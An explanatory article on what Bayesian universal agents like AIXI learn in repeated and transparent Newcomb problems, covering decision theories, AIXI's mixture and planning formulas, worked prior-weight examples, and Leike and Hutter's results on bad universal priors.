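# What Bayesian universal agents learn in repeated and transparent Newcomb problems

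## What are these problems, and what is a Bayesian universal agent?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of rational choice. A player decides how many of two boxes to take, and the contents of one box depend on an earlier prediction of that decision. A Bayesian universal agent is an idealised mathematical model of a learner, drawn from the theory of artificial intelligence. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment, shifts weight among them as evidence arrives, and acts to maximise its expected reward. The best-known example is AIXI, which Hutter (2003) described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Philosophers have mostly treated Newcomb's problem as a choice that a person faces once, with full knowledge of the rules. AIXI starts without that knowledge and has many rounds to acquire it, and how it ends up acting depends on details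 that the philosophical version can leave vague.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner's column for *Scientific American*, includes a later summary by Nozick. One box holds $1,000, and a second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the second (one-boxing). A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already predicted what the player will do. It put $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The player knows all of this.

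| | Million in the second box | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The argument for two-boxing is based on dominance. When the player chooses, the million is already either in the box or not, and the choice can't change that. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the table.

The argument for one-boxing is based on expected value. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the player makes. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. With p = 0.99, these are $990,000 and $11,000. They are equal at p = 0.5005, as many of Gardner's correspondents calculated. With these payoffs, the predictor therefore only has to be slightly better than chance for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff. Of the first batch of 148 letters from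 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. The other writers proposed ways of cheating or rejected the set-up.

Nozick objected to the expected-value argument with a case about inheritance. A man knows that his father was one of two people, only one of whom carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines people toward scholarship. The son would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a baseball player, but an academic career would be evidence of the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since no choice of career can change who the father was. He concluded that a correlation between an act and a state of the world is not enough to set dominance aside, and that it matters whether the act influences the state.

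Causal and evidential decision theory divide at exactly this point. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the one-shot forms side by side. Let s be a hidden state (here, whether the box is full), a the action, e the resulting percept (here, the payout) and u(e) its utility. Both theories choose the action with the highest expected utility, and they compute the expectation as follows:

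$$\text{Evidential:}\quad \sum_e u(e)\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

$$\text{Causal:}\quad \sum_e u(e)\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

The formulas differ only in the last factor. An evidential agent treats its action as evidence about the box, so it uses P(s | a). This gives one-boxing an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the agent one-boxes. A causal agent keeps the probability q it already gave to the box being full. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing $1,000,000q + $1,000, so the agent two-boxes for every value of q.

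The usual complaint against the causal answer is that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, defenders of the causal answer reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. They can also grant that a rational person should cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor, but still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational. They then judge the act separately from the disposition behind it, and a predictor may respond to either.

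Everitt and colleagues also consider the statistician Leonard Savage's older approach, which requires only the probability of each percept given each action. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem does not give these probabilities. Either evidential or causal probabilities could fill the gap, and Savage's theory gives no reason to prefer one over the other. AIXI plans in Savage's manner, but unlike the player in the philosophers' version, it has a record of earlier rounds from which to estimate the missing probabilities.

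### Repetition, and three kinds of predictor

In each round of the repeated version, the predictor decides whether to put the million in the second box, the agent acts, and the agent receives its money. The four possible payouts are all different, so even with an opaque box the agent can work out afterwards whether the million was there. It never observes the payout the other action would have brought.

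Leslie (1991) imagines a player with a long record of this kind. He has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, each time deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Whenever he opened the opaque box, he found a message signed "Professor Laplace". The message has two versions, and in one of them the professor claims to have foreseen that he would open both boxes.

In the transparent version, the player sees whether the million is in the box before choosing. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor fills the box if and only if it predicted that the player would one-box on seeing the million.

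These descriptions don't specify how the predictor makes its forecast. Nozick allowed that it might be a graduate student from another planet who measures brain states, or God. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes a predictor that was correct in 99% of previous cases but gives no method. For a learner, three possibilities need separate names. One of them involves the agent's policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every possible history.

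| Predictor | What the forecast goes by | Forecasts when the agent tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Act-matching | The action actually taken, which it matches with fixed accuracy | As accurate as ever |
| History-based | A rule applied to the agent's earlier actions | Right half the time |
| Policy-based | The agent's policy, including its action probabilities, but not the outcome of any random draw | Right half the time |

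Leslie's professor looks like an act-matching predictor, because he appears to succeed even against choices made as randomly as possible. Nozick's stipulation suggests a policy-based predictor instead. His being leaves the second box empty if it expects the player to base the choice on a random event, so it responds to the randomising itself and need not foresee the result. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, has the predictor compute a probability that the player will one-box and fill the box with that probability. If the predictor knows the player's policy, this rule is also policy-based. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give autonomous vehicles as an example outside the thought experiment, since human drivers come to anticipate a vehicle's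 driving style and respond to that as well as to its individual manoeuvres.

These distinctions between predictors matter little to a player who chooses only once, because the payoff table is the same for all of them. The evidential calculation needs only the probability of a full box given each action, and the causal calculation needs only the player's current probability that the box is full. The problem statement can specify these probabilities whatever mechanism the predictor uses.

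What an agent learns from payouts depends on how the predictor works. Suppose an agent chooses by a fair coin for many rounds. Against an act-matching predictor with 99% accuracy, its one-boxing rounds average about $990,000 and its two-boxing rounds about $11,000. Under Hoang's rule, with a predictor that knows about the coin, the box is full half the time whichever way the coin lands, so one-boxing averages $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. A history-based predictor that forecasts a repeat of the previous choice produces the same averages within each round, but each act of one-boxing also puts a million dollars in the next round's box, which does not happen under Hoang's rule. An agent that compared only same-round averages could not tell these two predictors apart.

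### How AIXI works

Hutter models agent and environment as two computing machines that take turns. In each cycle the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept. A percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read. In Newcomb's problem the predictor is part of the environment, so it can read the agent's actions but not the calculation that produced them.

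In round t, the agent takes action $a_t$ and receives percept $e_t$, which includes the reward $r_t$. The history before round t is $h_{<t} = a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Dividing the dollar amounts by 1,001,000 puts them in this range without changing any preference. It turns $1,000 into about 0.001 and $1,000,000 into about 0.999.

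**Environment models.** A hypothesis about the world takes the form of a chronological environment model, usually written ν. It gives the probability of each percept from the history and the actions so far, and never from later actions:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

The left side is the probability that ν gives to the percepts $e_1,\ldots,e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1,\ldots,a_t$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which ν assigns no probability. For example, in a "matching" model, the payout includes the million with probability 0.99 after one-boxing and 0.01 after two-boxing. In an "independent" model, the probability is 0.5 after either action. Both models are chronological because the condition restricts the order in which actions and percepts enter the formula, and the payout comes after the action even if somebody filled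 the box long before.

**The universal mixture.** AIXI does not pick one model. It takes a weighted sum over a class M of models:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in M}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),\qquad w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here ξ is the universal mixture and $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of model ν. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The class M holds all lower semicomputable chronological models, including every computable one. A model is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below, though there may be no way to compute how close the approximation is. Program length, and therefore the prior, depends on the choice of programming language, and Leike proves that unlucky or adversarial priors can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

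**The posterior update.** As percepts come in, each model gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted them, given the actions that the agent took:

$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t})=w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}$$

This is the posterior weight of ν. As an example, consider a class with only the two example models, with a prior weight of 0.2 on matching and 0.8 on independent. The agent one-boxes and finds the million. Matching assigned that payout a probability of 0.99 and independent assigned it 0.5, so the weight of matching rises to 0.198/0.598, or about 0.33. A second round with the same result raises it to about 0.49. If the box had been empty in the first round, the weight of matching would have dropped to about 0.005. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, since the real mixture contains infinitely many models, and many of them depend on the whole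 history.

The update does not score models on how well they predict the agent's own action, so the weights change only after the payout, not when the agent decides to one-box. An evidential agent, by contrast, revises its opinion of the hidden state from the action alone. AIXI's forecast of the payout may still depend heavily on the action, because models such as matching predict different payouts for different actions. With the starting weights above, the mixture gives a 0.598 chance of finding the million after one-boxing (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.5) and a 0.402 chance after two-boxing.

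**Planning.** Hutter's original agent has a fixed lifetime and maximises the sum of its rewards. Leike uses a general discount function, which keeps the total finite even for an agent that never stops. In the most common form, each round of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent effectively looks further ahead when γ is higher. With γ = 0.9, about 99% of the total weight falls within the next 44 rounds; with γ = 0.99, within the next 459. If the predictor relies on earlier choices, the reward for one-boxing arrives a round late, so a sufficiently impatient agent has no reason to one-box.

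AIXI then chooses an action with the highest value under the mixture:

$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}V(h_{<t}a)$$

$$V(ha)=\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid ha)\Big[(1-\gamma)\,r(e)+\gamma\max_{a'}V(hae\,a')\Big]$$

V(ha) is the value of taking action a after history h. The sum runs over every possible percept e, and ξ(e | ha) is the mixture's probability for e, an average of the models' predictions under their posterior weights. Inside the bracket, r(e) is the immediate reward, and the last term is the value of the best next action a′ after a and e are added to the history. The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1. The formula evaluates the next action with the weights the agent would hold by then, so the plan accounts for what the agent would learn from an action. The agent may therefore try something that looks slightly worse now if what it would learn is valuable enough later.

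AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can run it, and Hutter calls this the model's major drawback. Firm claims about its behaviour therefore have to come from proofs, and experiments have to use simpler learners. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) nonetheless presents AIXI as a complete theory of AI that reduces the conceptual problems to computational ones.

Newcomb predictors cast some doubt on that claim. Hoang points out that in AIXI's framework, a percept may depend on past data and the latest action, but not on the agent's policy or how likely the agent was to take that action. Unlimited computing power would not remove this restriction. Act-matching and history-based predictors with computable rules fit within it, but a policy-based predictor does not, at least when described that way, so AIXI must rely on whichever models in its class best imitate the payouts.

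A repeated game can go three ways. In lasting two-boxing, the agent takes both boxes in every round from some point on, either because the evidence supports doing so or because the agent never gathered the evidence that would have changed its choice. In learned one-boxing, the payouts lead the mixture to forecast a higher discounted return from leaving the $1,000 behind, and the agent keeps leaving it. The agent may also keep switching between the two actions forever, which could happen if a long run of either choice changed the payouts in a way that made the other look better.

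## What does the agent learn when the box is opaque and the prediction matches the act?

An act-matching predictor, whose forecast agrees with the actual choice at a fixed rate, say 99%, is the easiest kind for AIXI to learn about. Once AIXI has tried both one-boxing and two-boxing in enough rounds, it expects the million after one-boxing and an empty box after two-boxing, so it one-boxes. A causal decision theorist would object that the million is in the box or missing before the agent acts. AIXI's models can't account for that objection because they don't represent when the box was filled.

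### Foreseen contents and caused contents

A short program can implement the matching model from the earlier example. After the agent acts, the program outputs, with probability 0.99, the contents that fit a correct forecast. Otherwise it outputs the opposite contents.

The program can read the action before it sets the box's contents, whereas a real predictor fills the box beforehand. This meets the chronological condition, which allows a percept to depend on the current action. In the opaque version, the payout is the first percept that carries information about the contents, and it arrives after the act. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* writes the environment's output as U(q, a₁…aₘ), where a universal machine U runs the environment program q with the agent's actions as input.

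Suppose a predictor studies the agent in the morning, foresees its choice with 99% accuracy and fills the box accordingly. Now suppose instead that there is no predictor, and a machine under the table reads the agent's action and then, with 99% reliability, slides the million into the box if the agent one-boxed or leaves it out if the agent two-boxed. A causal decision theorist would two-box in the first case and one-box in the second. As chronological models, the two cases are identical, because both give the million a probability of 0.99 after one-boxing and 0.01 after two-boxing, whatever the history. A model in AIXI's class is only a rule for assigning probabilities to percepts, so "my act was foreseen" and "my act fills the box" are a single hypothesis with a single weight, and one-boxing has the higher expected reward under it.

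If a model in AIXI's class fixes the box's contents before it reads the action, the contents can match the action 99% of the time only if the history makes the action that predictable, because the action is an input that the model doesn't generate. If the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, such a model is right half the time, however sophisticated it is. To do better, it would have to use the action itself to set the contents. A model that generated both the action and the contents from a common cause could avoid this limit, but AIXI's class contains no models that assign probabilities to actions.

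The record of payouts thus supplies the probabilities that Savage's approach leaves open, and they are the ones an evidential agent would use.

All of this holds even if the predictor is not computable. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, though the program may have no way to detect when that has happened. A being that reliably foresaw AIXI's actions might therefore need powers that no computer has. The game can still fall within AIXI's class of environments, because only the probability of each payout, given the history and the action, has to be computable. Here those probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, which a short program can produce. Hutter assumes only that the environment follows a computable probability distribution, as this game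 does. AIXI's prior therefore gives the true environment a positive weight, a condition that researchers call a grain of truth.

A convergence theorem applies in such cases. According to *The New AI*, the mixture's probability for each new percept, given the agent's earlier percepts and actions, converges to the true probability if that true probability is computable. The theorem covers only forecasts along the history that the agent actually produces, so it doesn't guarantee a correct forecast for an action the agent never takes.

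### How fast the evidence builds up

This illustration uses invented prior weights and is not a published result. It includes only two models, the matching model and one in which a fair coin decides the box's contents each round. Suppose the matching model's program is 20 bits longer than the coin model's. The prior odds of the matching model against the coin model are then 2⁻²⁰, or about one to a million.

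Whenever the contents agree with the action, the matching model gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the coin model gave it 0.5. The odds therefore grow by a factor of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, whichever action the agent took. After n such rounds in a row, they stand at

$$2^{-20}\times 1.98^{\,n}$$

Let w be the weight of the matching model. The mixture gives a full box a probability of 0.5 + 0.49w after one-boxing and 0.5 − 0.49w after two-boxing. One-boxing therefore raises the chance of a million by 0.98w and costs a certain $1,000. It pays within the same round as soon as

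$$980{,}000\,w>1{,}000,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w>0.00102$$

| Correct forecasts so far | Odds, matching to coin | Weight of matching | Expected gain from one-boxing in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 0.000001 | −$999 |
| 5 | about 1 to 34,500 | 0.00003 | −$972 |
| 10 | 1 to 1,132 | 0.0009 | −$135 |
| 11 | 1 to 572 | 0.0017 | +$711 |
| 15 | 1 to 37 | 0.026 | about +$24,600 |
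| 20 | 1 to 1.2 | 0.45 | about +$440,000 |
| 21 | 1.6 to 1 | 0.62 | about +$605,000 |
| 28 | 193 to 1 | 0.995 | about +$974,000 |

The agent switches to one-boxing long before it is convinced that its action matters. After 11 rounds, it still gives the coin model more than 99.8% of the weight, but it one-boxes because a very small chance that its action matters is worth more than $1,000 when $1,000,000 is at stake. The coin model's weight falls to one half only after about 21 rounds.

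A wrong forecast cuts the matching model's odds against the coin model by a factor of 50, because the coin model gave that outcome a probability of 0.5 and the matching model only 0.01. It takes nearly six correct rounds to recover. If the predictor really is 99% accurate, such errors are rare enough to slow learning only slightly. On average, each round adds about 0.92 bits of evidence for matching, so 20 bits take about 22 rounds.

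The table considers only the next payout. Because AIXI also plans ahead, it might one-box sooner.

### Why both actions have to occur

With only two models, it makes no difference which action the agent takes during those rounds. Even eleven rounds of two-boxing, each with an empty box, would make one-boxing look attractive. This result is an artefact of the small model class. The full mixture also contains a "nearly always empty" model, in which the box is full with probability 0.01 whatever the agent does. While the agent keeps two-boxing, this model and the matching model give every payout the same probability. Both gain posterior weight relative to the coin model, but the ratio of their weights stays constant.

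The prior therefore determines which program the agent favors. Suppose the nearly-empty program is 11 bits shorter than the matching program. It starts with 2,048 times the matching program's weight, and that ratio is unchanged after a thousand rounds of two-boxing. By then the coin model has almost no weight, and the matching program has a weight of about 0.0005. One-boxing has an expected loss of about $520 compared with two-boxing, so an agent that cares only about the next payout keeps two-boxing.

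If the agent one-boxed once and found the million, the odds against matching would fall by a factor of 99, from 2,048 to 1 to about 21 to 1. Matching would then have a weight of about 0.046, and the expected gain from one-boxing again would be about $44,000. Finding the million a second time would bring the odds to nearly five to one in favor of matching. This calculation doesn't establish whether AIXI would ever one-box in the first place.

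Mixing the two actions is less informative when the agent follows a fixed schedule. Suppose it one-boxes in every tenth round and two-boxes in the rest. A model in which the box is usually full in every tenth round and usually empty in the others, whatever the agent does, fits the record as well as a model in which the prediction matches the act. The two models give different predictions only when the agent departs from its schedule.

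An agent that wrongly expects a full box is more likely to discover its mistake than one that wrongly expects an empty box. The schedule model predicts a full box in the tenth round even if the agent two-boxes, so an agent that relied on it would take both boxes and probably find the million missing. An agent that relied on the nearly-empty model would also take both boxes, but doing so would produce no evidence against that model.

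### A forum dispute about AIXI

In 2014, participants in an online forum argued at length about whether AIXI would one-box. Nobody offered a proof, and the two sides were often discussing different games. Some meant a single trial for which the agent has full information, as in the philosophers' version, while others meant many trials. The arguments are easier to assess separately for each game.

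Those who expected AIXI to two-box assumed a single trial and a mature AIXI with a detailed grasp of the physical world. Their main proponent imagined that AIXI had watched the predictor get practically every one of 1,000 other agents right, while AIXI's own box sat untouched in view. He argued that this evidence would shift AIXI's weight onto physics-like programs in which the million is already in the box or already missing. Under each of these programs, AIXI would calculate that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The predictor could follow this reasoning without running AIXI's uncomputable formula, so it would leave the box empty and AIXI would get only $1,000. He accepted that AIXI's model class also contains programs in which its action determines the contents, but thought they would carry a complexity penalty because they need a special clause to read the action input for AIXI alone and handle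 every other player by ordinary prediction.

The other side had two main replies. The first was that if AIXI has enough evidence that the predictor is reliable, then by definition most of its weight must be on programs in which the contents match its next action. The second was that a program doesn't have to represent the contents at all before the payout. It can leave them undetermined, or run a full-box branch and an empty-box branch in parallel and discard the one that doesn't fit the action. An early version of the first reply described AIXI's programs as generating actions as well as percepts. Its proponent withdrew this description when an opponent pointed out that actions are inputs in AIXI's definition, but he maintained that the rest of his argument still held.

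The reply that relies on what "enough evidence" means is weak, because the 1,000 earlier games are evidence about other players. A physics-like program can explain those games by giving each player's choice and the matching forecast a common cause, and so can a program that adds the special clause for AIXI. The two programs differ only about AIXI's own round, which has not happened yet, so the comparison depends on how many extra bits the clause needs. By the threshold above, one-boxing is the better choice only if action-reading programs have a combined weight of at least about 0.001. If there is one such program and it fits the past equally well, it can be at most about ten bits longer than the physics-like program, which is very little for a clause that has to pick out the right input at the right moment.

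For a mature agent facing a single trial, the case for two-boxing is stronger, but it is still a plausibility argument. Nobody has shown that the shortest programs for a lifetime of percepts would model a physical world in which the box's contents are fixed in advance, and the answer may vary with the programming language that defines the prior. The argument doesn't apply to an agent with no relevant experience. One participant who favored one-boxing said that a learning algorithm of this kind couldn't be expected to do better than chance on a one-shot problem.

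The same participant thought that AIXI would quickly learn to one-box if it met the problem repeatedly, and that any toy learning program would do the same. Another explained why in terms of program length. A program that reads the action can reproduce the contents of every box without extra data, while a program that ignores the action has to store the contents separately. He guessed that reading the action would add less than a hundred bits to the program, and thought that a few hundred bits of evidence are easy to get.

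To make the actions vary, he imagined AIXI living in a house and receiving a reward in every cycle in which the house contained at least one dollar. Sometimes it would want more money to pay for better security, and at other times it would want less because a large sum might attract thieves. Its choices would change with its circumstances, and the prediction would be right each time.

The main proponent of two-boxing granted that over many trials AIXI should eventually try one-boxing, though this might take very long if it was firmly convinced that the contents didn't depend on its action. But he objected that a repeated game is no longer Newcomb's problem. He also argued that a program would need a routine to recognise each Newcomb round, perhaps at the fifth, 67th and 166th actions, and to use the right input each time.

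Over many trials, the bit count favours one-boxing as long as the agent's choices are hard to predict. The recognition routine adds to the program's length only once, but it saves bits in every round. Suppose it adds 100 bits, and the rival program, which fixes the contents in advance, can do no better than a fair coin. Each correct forecast then recovers about 0.99 bits. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff after 92 correct forecasts in a row, and the two programs are about equally probable after 102. The rival can avoid this loss only if it can predict the agent's choices from the history. That is easy when the agent always two-boxes, so in that case the argument for two-boxing holds however many rounds are played.

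A model in which the action determines the box's contents predicts the payout correctly for both actions, and AIXI's value formula uses only those predictions. Two-boxers also object that such a model is obviously false, and it may well be wrong about when the box was filled. That objection bears on whether AIXI understands the game, not on how it comes to play.

### An ordinary decision problem, and an experiment

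An act-matching predictor turns the repeated game into an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A single state is enough, because every round offers the same two actions with the same reward probabilities. This special case is called a two-armed bandit. The agent's action doesn't affect later rounds, so once the agent knows the reward probabilities, the best action is the same for every discount factor. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a wider class of environments, in which rewards and transitions may depend on the policy itself, but an act-matching predictor doesn't require that extension.

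The break-even accuracy depends only on the ratio of the two prizes. Let M be the value of a favourable forecast and k the sure extra from the second box. One-boxing has the higher expected payout when the accuracy p satisfies

$$p>\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{k}{M}\right)$$

With the usual prizes, the formula gives the earlier figure of 0.5005. Aryal and colleagues used prizes of $10 and $1 and found a threshold of 0.55, which matches the formula. Their experiment isn't evidence about learning, because their agent knew the reward table and the predictor's accuracy from the start. Their predictor also read the agent's policy, but this doesn't change the expected payout for an agent that always takes the same action, so the thresholds are the same.

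Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, did let their agents learn. Their example is an underwater robot that must decide whether to repair an oil leak and cannot communicate with a human who faces a similar choice. Repairing corresponds to one-boxing. After a forecast of "repair", repairing costs 2,000 and not repairing costs 1,000. After the opposite forecast, the costs are 4,000 and 3,000. Not repairing always costs 1,000 less, but a forecast of "repair" lowers the cost of either act by 2,000. The break-even accuracy is 0.75.

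The researchers fixed the predictor's accuracy for each simulation and ran two simple learners for 10,000 rounds, averaging the results over 50 runs. One learner used SARSA, a standard method that keeps an estimated value for each action and adjusts it slightly after every reward. The other averaged the rewards from each action. Neither had a description of the dilemma or a model of the predictor. SARSA learned not to repair when the accuracy was close to zero and to repair when it was very high. It chose roughly at random when the accuracy was near 0.75. The averaging learner behaved similarly and came even closer to the choice with the highest expected utility.

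This supports the forum claim that a toy learner can solve the repeated game, but only for a predictor of fixed accuracy. The simulation built that accuracy into the payouts, so the learners faced an ordinary bandit problem and no part of the simulation had to predict their actions. The experiment also guaranteed that the data would include both actions. The learners usually took the action with the higher estimated value, but SARSA was set to choose at random in one round out of ten. AIXI has no such rule and tries an action only when its own calculation favours it.

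## Will the agent ever try one-boxing?

AIXI has no built-in rule for experimenting, so whether it ever one-boxes depends on its prior and on how much it values future rewards. With some priors, it two-boxes forever, even though one-boxing would earn it a million dollars a round.

### What one trial is worth

The following calculation uses invented weights for illustration. The agent considers only two hypotheses. Under "always empty", two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Under "exact matching", the box is full exactly when the agent takes one box, so two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. One-boxing once reveals which hypothesis is true.

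If the box is always empty, the trial costs $1,000 once, and the agent goes back to two-boxing. If exact matching is true, the agent gains $999,000 in that round and in every round after it. With a discount factor γ, this stream is worth 999,000/(1 − γ) dollars today. Let p be the weight of exact matching. The trial pays when

$$p\cdot\frac{999{,}000}{1-\gamma}>(1-p)\cdot 1{,}000,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{1-\gamma}{999}$$

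Suppose the matching program is 20 bits longer than the always-empty program, so the odds of matching are 2⁻²⁰, or 1 to 1,048,576.

| Discount factor | Odds at which a trial breaks even | Expected gain from a trial at odds of 2⁻²⁰ | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 to 9,990 | −$990 | Never tries |
| 0.99 | 1 to 99,900 | −$905 | Never tries |
| 0.999 | 1 to 999,000 | −$47 | Never tries |
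| 0.9999 | 1 to 9,990,000 | +$8,527 | Tries in the first round |

The change comes at a discount factor γ of about 0.99905. Each tenfold cut in 1 − γ offsets about 3.3 extra bits of program length.

The "never" in the table is exact, because an agent that doesn't try one-boxing in the first round faces the same calculation in every later round. Constant two-boxing leaves the odds at 2⁻²⁰, since both hypotheses predict the same $1,000 each time, and under geometric discounting with a fixed γ, the future looks the same from every round. The main proponent of two-boxing in the forum dispute granted that AIXI should eventually try one-boxing, which concedes too much if the discount factor is fixed.

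An agent that grows more patient with age can eventually try one-boxing. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, mention a discount function that gives round t the weight $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. At round t, all future rounds together are worth about 2√t times the current one. At odds of 2⁻²⁰, trying one-boxing becomes worthwhile after roughly 275,000 rounds.

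An agent that never tries one-boxing won't be alerted by a failed forecast, because it expects $1,000 from two-boxing and receives $1,000. Leike proves that, given a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1.

Trying once may not be enough either. If both hypotheses include a 1% error rate, even a matching predictor sometimes leaves the box empty for a one-boxer. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9999 still one-boxes in the first round. If it finds the box empty, the odds of matching fall by a factor of 99, to about 1 to 104 million. This is well below the break-even point, so the agent two-boxes from then on. Against a predictor that really is 99% accurate, the chance that the agent gives up like this at some point is about 1%. Laurent Orseau calls this general pattern the "good enough effect", in which a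 Bayesian agent eventually settles for its current strategy because further exploration no longer seems worthwhile.

A gap of 20 bits may be too pessimistic. Both programs have to read the action, because the sure $1,000 depends on it, so they differ only in what they pay after one-boxing. Writing 1,000,000 in binary takes 20 bits, but there are only four possible payouts, and a code that numbers them needs two bits to specify one. On a machine that used such a code, the odds would be far higher than 2⁻²⁰, and even an impatient agent would probably try one-boxing. But the full mixture also contains other programs, including some in which one-boxing even once has terrible consequences.

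### Priors that punish the trial

Add a third hypothesis, "punishment", under which one act of one-boxing reduces that payout and all later ones to zero. Write $p_M$, $p_E$ and $p_P$ for the weights of exact matching, always empty and punishment. A trial now pays when

$$999\,p_M>(1-\gamma)\,p_E+p_P$$

As the agent becomes more patient, the always-empty term shrinks, but the punishment term does not change because both the punishment and the prize last forever. If punishment has more than 999 times the weight of matching, the agent two-boxes at every discount factor. Two-boxing also produces no evidence against punishment, because all three hypotheses predict that it yields $1,000.

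Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the full universal mixture can have this defect. They start with any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and a small positive number ε. They then define an environment ν that generates percepts exactly as ξ does for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives zero reward from then on, which they call going to hell. The new mixture is

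$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in the class keeps a positive weight. Leike and Hutter call the corresponding prior dogmatic, since it makes AIXI follow π, whatever π is, to avoid hell.

The proof compares the value of departing from π with the value of continuing with it. ν and ξ assign the same probability to every percept while the agent follows π, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε. Departing from π earns nothing under ν and at most 1, the highest possible reward, under ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Continuing with π is worth at least π's value under ξ, because π has the same value under both components. This proves the theorem that, after any history in which the agent has followed π and π's value under ξ exceeds ε, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one.

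Now let π be "always two-box". On the scale from 0 to 1, the sure $1,000 is a reward of about 0.001. Against a perfect act-matching predictor, constant two-boxing yields one fixed sequence of payouts, $1,000 every time. The value ξ gives to two-boxing is positive at each point in that sequence and approaches 0.001 by the convergence result above, so it never falls below some positive number. If ε is smaller than that number, the condition holds in every round and AIXI two-boxes forever. This application to Newcomb's problem is an inference from the theorem, but Leike and Hutter draw a very similar conclusion about bandit problems, where a dogmatic prior can trap AIXI on any arm with a nonzero expected reward. The game with an act-matching predictor is a two-armed bandit.

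AIXI stays locked into two-boxing only because the first box contains a small prize. If that box were empty too, a two-boxer facing a perfect predictor would get nothing, and its policy's value would fall below any ε. The theorem works for any computable policy that pays enough, so it does not show that two-boxing is AIXI's natural choice. With "always one-box" as π, the same construction would keep AIXI one-boxing even in an environment where two-boxing paid more.

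Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which AIXI is indifferent between all actions, provided it cares about only a fixed number of rounds, m. They modify the universal machine so that every program begins with m extra random bits, each of which may swap the two actions in one round. Averaged over these bits, the forecast payouts are the same whatever the agent does. An agent with this prior would see no reason to prefer either choice in Newcomb's problem, even after trying both, because it could not use what one-boxing paid in the last round to predict what one-boxing will pay in the next.

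### Could a natural machine avoid this?

The obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines behind these priors should count as unnatural. It is harder to say which machines are natural, and they report no answer.

The choice of universal Turing machine matters little for pure prediction. A universal predictor makes only a limited number of errors on any deterministic computable sequence, and switching machines changes that limit only by a constant. No such theorem can hold for AIXI, because its prior affects its actions and therefore the data it receives, whereas a predictor receives the same data whatever its prior.

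Leike and Hutter describe a serious attempt by Markus Müller in 2010 to find a natural machine. Müller considered the probability that one universal machine simulates another, based on the length of the program needed to do so. He looked for a stationary distribution, a set of weights on machines that this simulation process would leave unchanged. Such a distribution would have favoured some machines over others without anyone having to choose a starting point, but none exists.

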